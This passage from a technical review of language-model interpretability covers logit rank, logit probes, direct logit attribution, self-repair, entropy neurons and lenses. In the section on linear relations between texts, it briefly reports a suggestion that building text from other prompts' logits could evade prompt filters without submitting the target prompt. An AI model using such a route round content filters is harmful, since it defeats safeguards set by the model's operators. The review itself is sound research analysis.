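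If the columns cover all futures up to some length, a row contains everything needed to generate a continuation of that length. A low rank would mean that a short list of numbers summarises the history, and that every later logit is a linear function of that list.

The softmax bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the extended logit matrix has low rank. A model with one-dimensional activations could raise the logit of the full stop by 5 whenever the last two tokens are identical, and otherwise give every token the same logit. Its ordinary logit matrix would have rank 1. But if the histories and futures are all single tokens, the extended matrix's columns for the full stop have entries of about 5 where history and future match and 0 elsewhere. With 50,000 tokens, the extended matrix therefore has rank 50,000. Golowich and colleagues give a more general version of this argument.

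The full matrix has a row for every possible text, so the researchers sampled it. They took histories from the beginnings of up to 10,000 short passages and futures from the ends of up to 10,000 others, so most combinations join unrelated texts. For each future, they kept the 50 tokens with the highest probability under the model after that future alone. This gives up to about 5 billion entries. They tested two sizes of the open model OLMo, small versions of Llama and Gemma, and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

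To measure approximate rank, they used singular values. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices, and the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the sizes of these terms in decreasing order. Keeping the first $r$ terms gives the closest matrix of rank $r$, with a squared error equal to the sum of the remaining $\sigma_i^2$. In the tested models the singular values roughly followed a power law,

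$$\sigma_i \approx C\, i^{-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha \approx 0.536$ for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. In a matrix of independent random numbers, by contrast, they would all be of similar size.

When $\alpha$ is above $1/2$, the sum of all $\sigma_i^2$ stays bounded as the matrix grows, so a fixed rank achieves a given relative error for a matrix of any size. The required rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size when $\alpha$ is below $1/2$. Golowich and colleagues conclude that a constant rank should suffice even for the full matrix, since the exponent $\alpha$ stayed about the same in smaller samples.

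That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the fitted exponent, 0.536, is only just above the threshold. If the power law held exactly for every singular value, the best rank-500 approximation would miss about 24% of the squared size of a matrix with 10,000 rows, and 61% for an infinite one. Halving the unsquared error for the infinite matrix would require a rank more than 200 million times as large. The fit leaves out the largest singular value, so the real shares missed could be much smaller. The fitted exponent also tended to fall slightly as the matrix grew, and a further fall of 0.036 would bring it to the threshold.

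There is better evidence that training creates the structure. An untrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo had an exponent of only 0.374, although its width limits the single-token logits just as the trained model's does. The KL divergence between the model and its low-rank approximation dropped substantially early in pretraining, then rose slowly towards its final value. Golowich and colleagues leave the cause of both changes open.

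### Linear relations between texts

When a matrix has low rank, some rows are weighted sums of others. For the extended logit matrix, this means that one history's logits are approximately the same weighted sum of other histories' logits, whatever future follows. To test whether such a relation also holds for futures unlike the ones used to find it, Golowich and colleagues made nonsensical futures by shuffling all the tokens across the real futures.

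The column spaces of the low-rank approximations determine which relations between histories hold. The spaces for real and nonsensical futures overlapped far more than random spaces of the same dimension would. The relations also largely carried over between the trained models, including from transformers to Mamba.

In a more demanding test, they used the relations to write text. They fitted weights $v_h$ that expressed a target history's logits as a combination of the logits of 40,000 other histories. They then generated 15 tokens one at a time from

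$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_h v_h\, L_h\Big),$$

where $L_h$ is the vector of centred logits after history $h$ and the tokens generated so far. This is a product of the predictions for the other histories, each raised to a power that can be negative. For 50 targets, the result was closer to the 1-billion-parameter OLMo's own predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model limited to its last five tokens. It did worse with shuffled histories and futures, but still beat these baselines.

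A version that fitted the weights using only next-token logits did well on the first token and then deteriorated. This is strong evidence that the extended matrix has structure beyond the ordinary bottleneck. Golowich and colleagues suggest that such a procedure could evade filters on prompts, because it generates text without submitting the target to the model. But to fit the weights, they had to query the model on the target followed by various futures. They propose getting the weights from another model instead, but haven't tried this.

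A model has extended logit rank at most $d$ if and only if a $d$-dimensional state can generate its text in the following way. Each new token multiplies the state by a matrix chosen for that token and position, and a softmax over linear functions of the state gives the next token's probabilities. Real models have only approximately low rank, so this theorem describes an idealised version of them.

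### Are the logits simpler than the probabilities?

In a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) claim that modern language models have much more structure in their logits than in their raw probabilities. In principle, the probabilities could instead have more structure than the logits. For a hidden Markov model with $d$ states, like those in Shai and colleagues' belief experiments, the matrix of probabilities of futures given histories has rank at most $d$.

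They argue that different histories usually have almost no likely continuations in common. For example, a sentence about a Nigerian airfield and one about a submarine share hardly any probable next paragraphs. The rows of the probability matrix therefore have almost no overlap, so no row is close to a weighted sum of the others. They say this is easy to verify by experiment but report no measurements.

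The argument is plausible, but the two matrices contain different quantities. The probability matrix contains the probability of each whole future, which is almost zero when the future doesn't fit the history. The logit matrix contains next-token logits computed after the future has been appended to the history, whether it fits or not. A direct comparison would use next-token probabilities and next-token logits for the same pairs of history and future. The example of eight tokens on a circle shows that the probabilities can have a much higher rank than the logits in such a comparison, but it doesn't show how large the difference is in a trained model.

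Their experiment measured only the logits. They sampled 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and calculated the average absolute error of low-rank approximations, with ranks from 5 to 500. The error hardly changed when they used smaller samples of histories and futures, but it fell slowly with the rank $r$, as about $r^{-0.1}$. A hundredfold increase in rank reduced the error by about 37%, and halving it would take a rank about 1,000 times as large.

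The follow-up's main theorem gives an efficient algorithm for learning such a model by querying its logits. The theorem requires the error to fall as a much higher power of the rank, a gap Golowich and colleagues acknowledge. A simplified version of the algorithm learned to write readable sentences from TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, but it used a rank of 4,000.

Whether a rank counts as a good approximation also depends on the measure of error. Suppose an approximation adds 3 to the logit of a token with probability one in a million. The squared error is 9, but the KL divergence from the model to the approximation is only about 0.000016. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5 gives a squared error of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.12, about 7,500 times as much. The follow-up's average weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it consists mostly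 of errors on tokens the model would almost never produce. KL divergence is closer to what a reader of the text would notice, but it ignores structure among unlikely tokens.

### Rank and interpretable features

A low-rank logit matrix has a compact linear description, but low rank doesn't determine what the coordinates of that description mean. As with the activations, an invertible linear map can change the coordinates without changing any logit. Singular value decomposition picks one set of coordinates by choosing orthogonal directions in turn, each capturing as much of the remaining matrix as possible, but it doesn't favour directions that correspond to concepts.

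The number of concepts in a model can exceed the rank, because a space of 500 dimensions can contain thousands of distinct directions. A model can use these directions with little interference between them if only a few are active in any one text.

The rows reflect meaning to some extent. When Golowich and colleagues looked for the history with the most similar row, a sentence about an airstrip in Nigeria matched one about a Canadian air base, and a sentence about a German submarine matched one about a German floatplane. But any competent model would make similar predictions for similar texts. Researchers still need something like the word pairs of Park and colleagues, or a probe trained on labelled examples, to name a direction, and Golowich and colleagues list extracting concepts as an open question.

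### What the final logits keep

Fedzechkina and colleagues used probes to find out how much of a model's internal information survives in its logits. They showed images to three vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", to be answered in one word. The images were 2,400 computer-generated scenes of simple objects and a set of ordinary photographs, both with and without added noise. They then trained probes to recover properties of the image from three sources:

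- the residual vector at each layer;
- the final logits of a chosen set of tokens, from just "yes" and "no" up to 15 times the number of layers;
- the logits of "yes" and "no" at every layer, as estimated by the tuned lens, a method that translates intermediate activations into provisional predictions.

For Qwen3-VL-8B and the computer-generated scenes, linear probes gave these results, with accuracy averaged over classes:

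| Input to the probe | Type of noise | Object's colour | Object's shape | Object's size | Average error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Residual vector, best layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "no" at every layer | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| 2 final logits | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| One logit per layer of the model | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
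| Two logits per layer | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 15 logits per layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

All the logits in the last four rows come from the final layer, and the number of layers only determines how many logits are in each set. A few dozen of them were enough to recover the object's colour about as well as from the best residual vector. The set with two logits per layer contains as many numbers as the tuned-lens estimates. The final logits in that set did better on colour and shape, and the tuned-lens estimates did slightly better on the number of other objects.

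Fedzechkina and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that the top two logits predict the noise with high accuracy. Accuracy for the type of noise was between 0.37 and 0.51 in the three models, against 0.33 by chance. For the noise level, the squared error was still 77% or 78% of the baseline.

Some of the recovered information may come from the question instead of the image, since the question always named the object's shape and usually at least one other property. But the probes could recover properties that the question left out, with lower accuracy. In the photographs, they could detect whether a person was present when the question was about something else. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 0.50 (chance) with two logits, 0.73 with two logits per layer and 0.92 with 13 per layer.

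Under Roeder and colleagues' diversity condition, the logit differences of $d+1$ suitable tokens determine the last normalised activation $x$ exactly, so the final linear map loses no information. Information is lost when someone keeps only a few logits, or when earlier layers discard it. The softmax only makes the information hard to see, because the tokens that carry it can have tiny probabilities.

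A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. A person in a photograph can affect hundreds of logits without changing the model's answer to a question about a bicycle. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate another's output distribution could inherit such incidental information, but they did not test this.

Many commercial interfaces return only the 20 most likely tokens. To simulate this, Fedzechkina and colleagues replaced every hidden logit with the smallest visible one. With the largest set of tokens, accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for colour and from 1.00 to 0.64 for shape, both still well above chance. On two tasks, about 100 training examples were enough to beat chance, and accuracy levelled off at around 5,000.

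## Attributing logits to parts of the model

Because the last step is linear, researchers can also ask which parts of a model produced a prediction. With the normalisation scale fixed, each logit is a sum with one term per layer. Direct logit attribution computes those terms. Chughtai and colleagues used it in their study of factual recall.

### The calculation

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the vector $h_c$ that each component $c$ added to the residual stream at the last position. The token and position embeddings and any biases count as components, so the vectors sum to the last residual vector, $h = \sum_c h_c$.
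2. Record the normalisation scale $\sigma(h)$ and treat it as a constant from then on.
3. Choose two tokens $y$ and $y'$, and subtract their adjusted unembedding rows to get the direction $v = \tilde u_y - \tilde u_{y'}$.
4. Compute each component's contribution, $v \cdot h_c / \sigma(h)$.
5. Check that the contributions, plus the constant $b_y - b_{y'}$, add up to the logit difference that the model produced. A mismatch means that a component is missing or that there is a mistake in the treatment of the normalisation.

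A component can be a whole layer or part of one. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons, where each neuron adds a fixed vector of output weights multiplied by a single number, its activation.

For example, suppose a model with four dimensions, three components and RMSNorm is given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The adjusted unembedding row is $(1,1,0,0)$ for "Mary" and $(0,-1,0,0)$ for "John", so their difference is $v = (1,2,0,0)$.

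| Component | Vector $h_c$ | $v\cdot h_c$ | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 0, 0, 2) | −1 | −0.5 |
| Sum | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 6 | 3.0 |

The root mean square of $(2,2,2,2)$ is 2, so we divide each dot product by 2. The logits are 2 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", and their difference of 3 matches the contributions.

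The attribution depends on which comparison is chosen. A component that wrote $(2,-1,0,0)$ would raise the logits of both names equally and so contribute nothing to their difference, but it might still be why the model expects a name at all. To find such components, a researcher can replace $v$ with the centred row $\tilde u_y - \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average row over the vocabulary. The terms then add up to the centred logit of $y$, apart from a constant.

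### Why the same split fails for probabilities

Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only two tokens, so that a logit difference of 3 gives "Mary" a probability of 0.953. With no contributions from the components, the probability would be 0.5. Together the components raise it by 0.453, but there is no unique way to divide this increase among them.

Component 1 raises the probability by 0.381 if it is added first, but by only 0.222 if it is added last, because the other two have already moved the prediction towards the flat part of the curve. The effects of removing each component separately don't add up to the total either. The probability falls by 0.222 without component 1 and by 0.135 without component 2, and rises by 0.018 without component 3. These changes add up to a fall of 0.338, but the three components together raise the probability by 0.453.

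The shares add up if each component's effect is averaged over all possible orders of adding the components. This average is called the Shapley value in game theory, and here it gives shares of 0.300, 0.225 and −0.072. Unlike a logit contribution, a component's share depends on how much the other components add to the logit difference. For example, if a fourth component added 4 to the logit difference without changing the scale, the share of component 1 would shrink, although its vector and logit contribution would stay the same.

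### The indirect-object circuit

Prompts like the one about Mary and John come from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), an influential early study of how GPT-2 small completes such sentences with the name that occurs only once. The study measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference averaged 3.56 over more than 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35:1 for the correct name over the repeated one. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words could also follow.

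Three attention heads near the end of the model, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, attended to the correct name and raised its logit. Two others, the negative name movers, lowered it. The complete circuit had 26 heads, and some of the earlier ones directed the name movers' attention away from the repeated name but contributed little to the logits directly. Direct logit attribution would therefore show the last step of this computation but miss most of the earlier ones.

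### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs trace those earlier steps too. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced a model's MLP layers with a trained substitute made of sparse features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. For each prompt, they held the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another's input linear. The graph shows these effects as weighted edges.

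The graph ends in nodes for candidate next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues added the most probable tokens until these covered 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, the graph would have nodes only for A and B. The edges into each node measure effects on the token's logit minus the mean logit, not on its probability.

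Measuring effects on logits avoids saturation. If the edges measured effects on a log-probability instead, the graph of a confident prediction would be nearly empty. But the mean logit is a weak baseline. A feature that raises the logits of all names equally appears to support "Mary", because most of the vocabulary isn't names. To explain why the model chose "Mary" over "John", we have to compare the edges into both nodes.

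### What single neurons do to the logits

For a neuron, a researcher can calculate the pattern of its direct effects without running the model, by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding. This gives the relative effect on each token, and the size then depends on the activation and the normalisation scale. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for models with the GPT-2 architecture that differed only in their random starting weights. In the later layers they found three common patterns:

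- Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, and leave most others nearly unchanged.
- Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, for example all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons raise one part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. One of them separates tokens that begin with a space from those that don't.

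Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the model onwards, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the very last layers. The pattern was similar in all five versions of GPT-2 medium and in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Suppression neurons were most active when the next token did belong to the set they suppress. Someone who looked only at when a neuron that suppresses years is active could easily conclude that it predicts years, when it makes them less likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that prediction and suppression neurons for the same set work as an ensemble, whose members make partly independent errors and together give a better-calibrated estimate. That would be another case of combining evidence by adding logits, but they did not test whether the errors are independent.

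### Erasure

A component's direct contribution can be correct and still misrepresent the component's importance. Suppose that direct logit attribution assigns a contribution of 4 to a head in the first layer, and −3.9 to a later head that reads the first head's output. Removing the first head would also remove the second contribution, so the logit difference would fall by only 0.1.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of erasure in a small four-layer model. Several heads in the third layer consistently removed much of what one head in the first layer had written. On some prompts, these third-layer heads seemed to contribute substantially to the prediction. When the researchers stopped them from reading the first-layer head's output, most of their apparent contribution disappeared.

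Clearing information from the residual stream could be useful because the stream has a limited number of dimensions. If only the next few layers use a piece of information, removing it afterwards makes room for something else. Dao and colleagues call this memory management. If the model does this, the early head's contribution to the logits may be a side effect of writing information for a middle layer to use.

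When later heads erase what an earlier head wrote, the contributions still sum to the correct logit, but it is a mistake to treat each one as evidence for or against a token. A researcher who suspects erasure can group the earlier head with the heads that erase its output, or ablate the earlier head and see whether the later contributions change.

### Self-repair

Removal experiments are complicated by the fact that the rest of the model can compensate for the missing part. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only about 5%, though they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had started to copy the correct name.

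In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model given factual prompts. When they disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct token. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. This compensation occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have made the model robust to missing parts.

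The late MLP layers show how erasure and self-repair are related. If a later layer always writes −0.5 times what a head contributed, a head that contributes 4 to a logit has a net effect of 2, which looks like partial erasure in the intact model. When a researcher removes the head, the later layer's −2 disappears too, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 4 and the model appears to have repaired half of the damage. Backup name movers are different because they add support that was mostly absent before the removal.

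In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested how general self-repair is by removing single attention heads from several families of models and measuring the effect on ordinary training text. Self-repair occurred across the families, but it usually restored only part of the head's direct contribution. It varied a lot between prompts, and later components sometimes overcompensated.

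Direct logit attribution describes the run that took place. The name movers supplied the answer in the intact model, regardless of what would have happened without them. Removing a component tests what the model does without it, and may put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, so a small drop after removal doesn't prove that the component contributed nothing to the original run. Showing that the model needed a component does require an intervention, because even a large direct contribution doesn't establish necessity.

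### The normalisation scale

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the final normalisation, which could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual vector. The model then divides by a smaller scale, which enlarges the contributions of the remaining components.

This also means that direct logit attribution differs from the effect of removing a component even when no later layer reacts. In the three-component example, recomputing the scale after each removal gives:

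| Component removed | Contribution with the scale fixed | Actual fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 1.82 |

The actual effects don't add up to the logit difference of 3. Component 2 shows the largest discrepancy because much of its vector lies along the third coordinate, which doesn't affect either name but does lengthen $h$. Write $s$ for the original scale and $s'$ for the scale without component $c$. The actual fall then differs from the fixed-scale contribution by

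$$\frac{v\cdot(h-h_c)}{s}\left(1-\frac{s}{s'}\right).$$

The first factor is the combined contribution of all the other components. If this contribution is 10 and the removal changes the scale by 1%, the discrepancy is about 0.1, which can exceed the contribution of a minor head.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the discrepancy in GPT-2 small. For every attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the last residual vector, recalculated the correct token's logit and compared the change with the fixed-scale contribution. On 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, the average absolute discrepancy was 49% of the average absolute effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. (The same measure gives 53% for the toy example, which is a coincidence.)

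That is a large error for a method that many researchers treat as nearly exact. It may be less serious for logit differences. Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of a single token, so if the unembedding rows were not centred, part of the discrepancy could be a shift common to all tokens, which cancels in a logit difference. The error also depends on the question, because the scale has to be held fixed for the parts to sum to the logit difference of an actual run, but has to be recomputed to predict what happens without a head.

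### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues also removed the source of the discrepancy by replacing division by $\sigma(h)$ with division by a constant, the average scale at the moment of replacement. Replacing every normalisation step at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model a little further after each replacement. An extra term in the training loss encouraged the residual vectors at different positions to have similar scales. As a control, they trained another copy of each model further by the same amount with LayerNorm in place.

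On a filtered version of the Pile, a large public collection of text, the average losses were:

| Model | Original | Further training with LayerNorm | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The losses rose only slightly, so these models can predict text nearly as well without LayerNorm's nonlinearity. In the converted GPT-2 small, direct logit attribution exactly matched the effect of subtracting a head's output from the last residual vector, as it must when the scale is constant. Erasure and self-repair by later layers can still occur, because neither depends on the final normalisation. A gradient-based approximation to activation patching became no more accurate, which suggests that other nonlinearities cause most of its errors.

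The normalisation does prevent extreme losses on unusual text. On the unfiltered text, the average loss of the converted GPT-2 XL was 130, against 2.44 for the original. Three passages out of 10,000 caused nearly all of the increase. They contained tabs and other special characters absent from the further training text, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. LayerNorm makes a loss of that size practically impossible because it fixes the length of the normalised vector, which limits how far apart two logits can be.

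The converted models are useful for testing interpretability methods, but they don't behave exactly like the originals. In GPT-2 medium, the entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, meaning the converted model was more confident. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. One reason may be that LayerNorm controls confidence in the original models.

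### Entropy neurons

Suppose a neuron in the last layer of the three-component model adds $(0,0,0,4)$ to the residual stream. Both names' unembedding rows are zero in the fourth coordinate, so direct logit attribution gives the neuron a contribution of exactly zero. But the last residual vector becomes $(2,2,2,6)$, and its scale rises from 2 to 3.46. This divides both names' logits by 1.73, and the odds of "Mary" against "John" fall from 20:1 to under 6:1.

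If the model uses RMSNorm and no token uses the fourth coordinate, this is the same as raising the temperature to 1.73, which flattens the distribution without reordering the tokens. With LayerNorm, the match is only approximate because the scale doesn't divide the constants $b_y$.

Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron by looking for large weights that seemed to be wasted. A neuron that keeps large weights despite weight decay presumably does something useful. In one version of GPT-2 medium, a neuron had the 15th-largest weights of all neurons, yet its direct effects varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron. It was in the last layer, so no later layer could use its output.

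Gurnee and colleagues then set the neuron's activation to a series of fixed values and compared the results with those for 20 ordinary neurons. Larger values greatly increased the normalisation scale and the entropy, but barely changed the rank of the correct token. A neuron in the previous layer wrote in almost the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886) and had the opposite effect. They called the first an entropy neuron and the second an anti-entropy neuron.

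Raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy instead, which they took as a sign that the mechanism might be more complicated. Geometry alone could explain some of these cases, because adding a vector can shorten the residual vector when the two point in strongly opposing directions. In the toy model, adding $(0,0,0,-2)$ cancels the fourth coordinate, reduces the scale to 1.73 and raises the odds to about 32:1. The effect of an entropy neuron therefore depends on what other components have written in its direction.

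### How much of the effect goes through the normalisation

Setting a neuron to extreme values doesn't show what it does on ordinary text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, replaced each neuron's activation with its average instead and measured the change in the loss in two ways. The total effect is the average absolute change when the normalisation scale can respond. The direct effect is the average absolute change when the scale keeps its original value. They then computed

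$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}} .$$

If a neuron's total effect is 0.010 and its direct effect is 0.002, the measure is 0.8, so 80% of the effect disappears when the scale can't change. The two routes can oppose each other, so the measure does not truly divide the effect into parts. If the direct route raises the loss by 0.02 on every token and the change of scale lowers it by 0.03, the total effect is 0.01 and the measure is −1.

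In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the last layer. The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but for the entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it.

They also found out where the entropy neurons write. The unembedding of GPT-2 small turns 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits, so it has no need to waste any of the 768. Yet its singular values fall sharply to nearly zero for roughly the last dozen directions. A vector in those directions has almost no effect on the logit differences, so they form what Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into it. (The researchers first centred the unembedding, so a direction that shifts all logits equally also counts as null.)

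Similar neurons exist in the other models examined, but they depend on the normalisation to different degrees. The normalisation accounts for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. The name "entropy neuron" may still fit in Pythia and Gemma 2B, but most of the effect there must come from something else, such as small direct changes to many logits. Training with dropout seems to enlarge the null space. Of two versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so.

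### When models use them

Stolfo and colleagues found that one entropy neuron in GPT-2 small acted as a hedge against confident errors. They capped the neuron's activation at its average and compared the loss on each token with and without the cap. On average, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right, but it greatly reduced the loss on some tokens where the model was confident and wrong.

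The neuron was particularly important for repeated text. When 100 tokens occur twice in a row, the model can copy the continuation from the first occurrence and becomes very confident. Limiting the neuron to its average activation from the first occurrence lowered the entropy during the second by up to 70%. Disabling attention heads that detect repetition lowered the neuron's activation, so these heads seem to activate the neuron during copying and thereby moderate the model's confidence.

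Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which change the model's confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the centred logarithm of its frequency in text. Uncertain predictions tend to resemble the token frequencies, so shifting a prediction towards those frequencies usually makes it less confident.

One such neuron in Pythia 410M moved the predictions closer to the token frequencies, but it did so by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. This probably worked because the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. Direct logit attribution correctly shows which tokens the neuron favours, but on its own it would suggest the wrong effect on confidence.

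### Removing the neurons

Baroni and colleagues used their converted models to test the proposed mechanism. In the original GPT-2 medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same replacement changed neither. This is strong evidence that in GPT-2 medium these neurons work through the normalisation scale. The corresponding neurons in GPT-2 XL behaved differently, and the researchers don't explain why.

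The small change in the loss is less informative than it seems. For a well-calibrated model, the loss is near its minimum with respect to the overall scale of the logits, so a small change of scale hardly affects it. If the four-token distribution from the earlier sections is exactly right, multiplying all its logits by 1.02 lowers the entropy by about 3% but raises the expected loss by only about 0.03%. Any slight change of temperature would likewise affect the entropy much more than the loss. A tiny change in the average loss can also hide larger effects on individual tokens, like the hedging in GPT-2 small.

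Entropy neurons probably don't explain all the effects of removing LayerNorm. In GPT-2 small, disabling three of them in the control model lowered its entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

### Confidence after post-training

After a language model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This post-training often changes how confident the model is. Du, Li and colleagues investigated whether entropy neurons cause this change (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025). They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each model's last MLP layer, they took the quarter of neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten whose direct effects varied least across the vocabulary.

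Between 8 and 10 of these neurons were the same before and after post-training, depending on the pair of models. A statistic that combines the size of their weights with the variance of their direct effects also changed very little, usually by less than 1%. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't account for the differences in confidence.

The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that post-training hardly changes which neurons have the weights of an entropy neuron. How much such a neuron flattens a prediction also depends on its activation and on the rest of the residual vector, and post-training could change both. In the LayerNorm experiments, for example, Baroni and colleagues found the same three entropy neurons in the original, control and converted versions of GPT-2 medium, but their effect was weaker in the control and absent in the converted model. To rule out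 entropy neurons as the cause of the difference in confidence, one would have to compare their activations on the same text before and after post-training, or disable them in both models and see whether the difference remains.

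## Decoding intermediate layers into logits

Direct logit attribution splits the last residual vector into the contributions of earlier components. A researcher can also take the whole residual vector after an earlier layer and convert it into a score for every token, as if the model ended there. Methods that do this are called lenses, and they can reveal steps of a computation that never appear in the output. But the exact linear relation between activations and logits holds only at the last layer, so every lens must approximate the layers it skips.

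### One formula for three lenses

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual vector after layer $\ell$, and $h_L$ the last one. Each lens turns $h_\ell$ into a substitute for the last vector, then applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

$$\hat h = M_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell,\qquad z_y = \frac{\tilde u_y\cdot\hat h}{\sigma(\hat h)} + b_y .$$

The lenses differ only in the matrix $M_\ell$ and the constant vector $c_\ell$.

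The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses $h_\ell$ as it is. $M_\ell$ is then the identity matrix $I$, and $c_\ell$ is zero. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if $f_m$ is the output of layer $m$,

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{m>\ell} f_m .$$

The logit lens drops the sum of the later layers' updates. This works if the model already stores its intermediate results along the directions that the unembedding uses, but the middle layers don't have to do so. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that the logit lens favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

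Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which learns $M_\ell$ and $c_\ell$ separately for each layer. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, calculates its matrix from derivatives instead. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic. Its constant $c_\ell$ is zero, and its matrix is

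$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The derivative is a matrix whose entries show how fast each entry of the last vector at position $t'$ changes with each entry of the intermediate vector at position $t$. The average covers all positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and a thousand samples of text. (The published code adds up the derivatives over $t'$, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues. For samples of equal length this differs from an average over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.)

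When both positions are the same, differentiating the sum of layer outputs gives

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{m>\ell}\frac{\partial f_{m,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} .$$

The logit lens is therefore the case $J_\ell = I$, in which changing $h_\ell$ doesn't change what the later layers add to the residual stream. The J-lens also includes the average effect of $h_\ell$ on what those layers add, including effects that attention carries to later positions. No layers follow the last one, so the two lenses agree there.

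The J-lens also gives each token a direction at every layer, $v_y = J_\ell^\top \tilde u_y$, whose dot product with $h_\ell$ determines the token's logit up to the normalisation scale. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) average these directions for words of doubt, subtract the average for words of certainty, and use the resulting direction to track where a model becomes uncertain during a long chain of reasoning.

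### What the outputs mean

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens estimates the model's final prediction, using whatever information in $h_\ell$ helps to guess it. The J-lens gives the tokens that an activation like $h_\ell$ makes more likely on average across many contexts, either now or later in the text.

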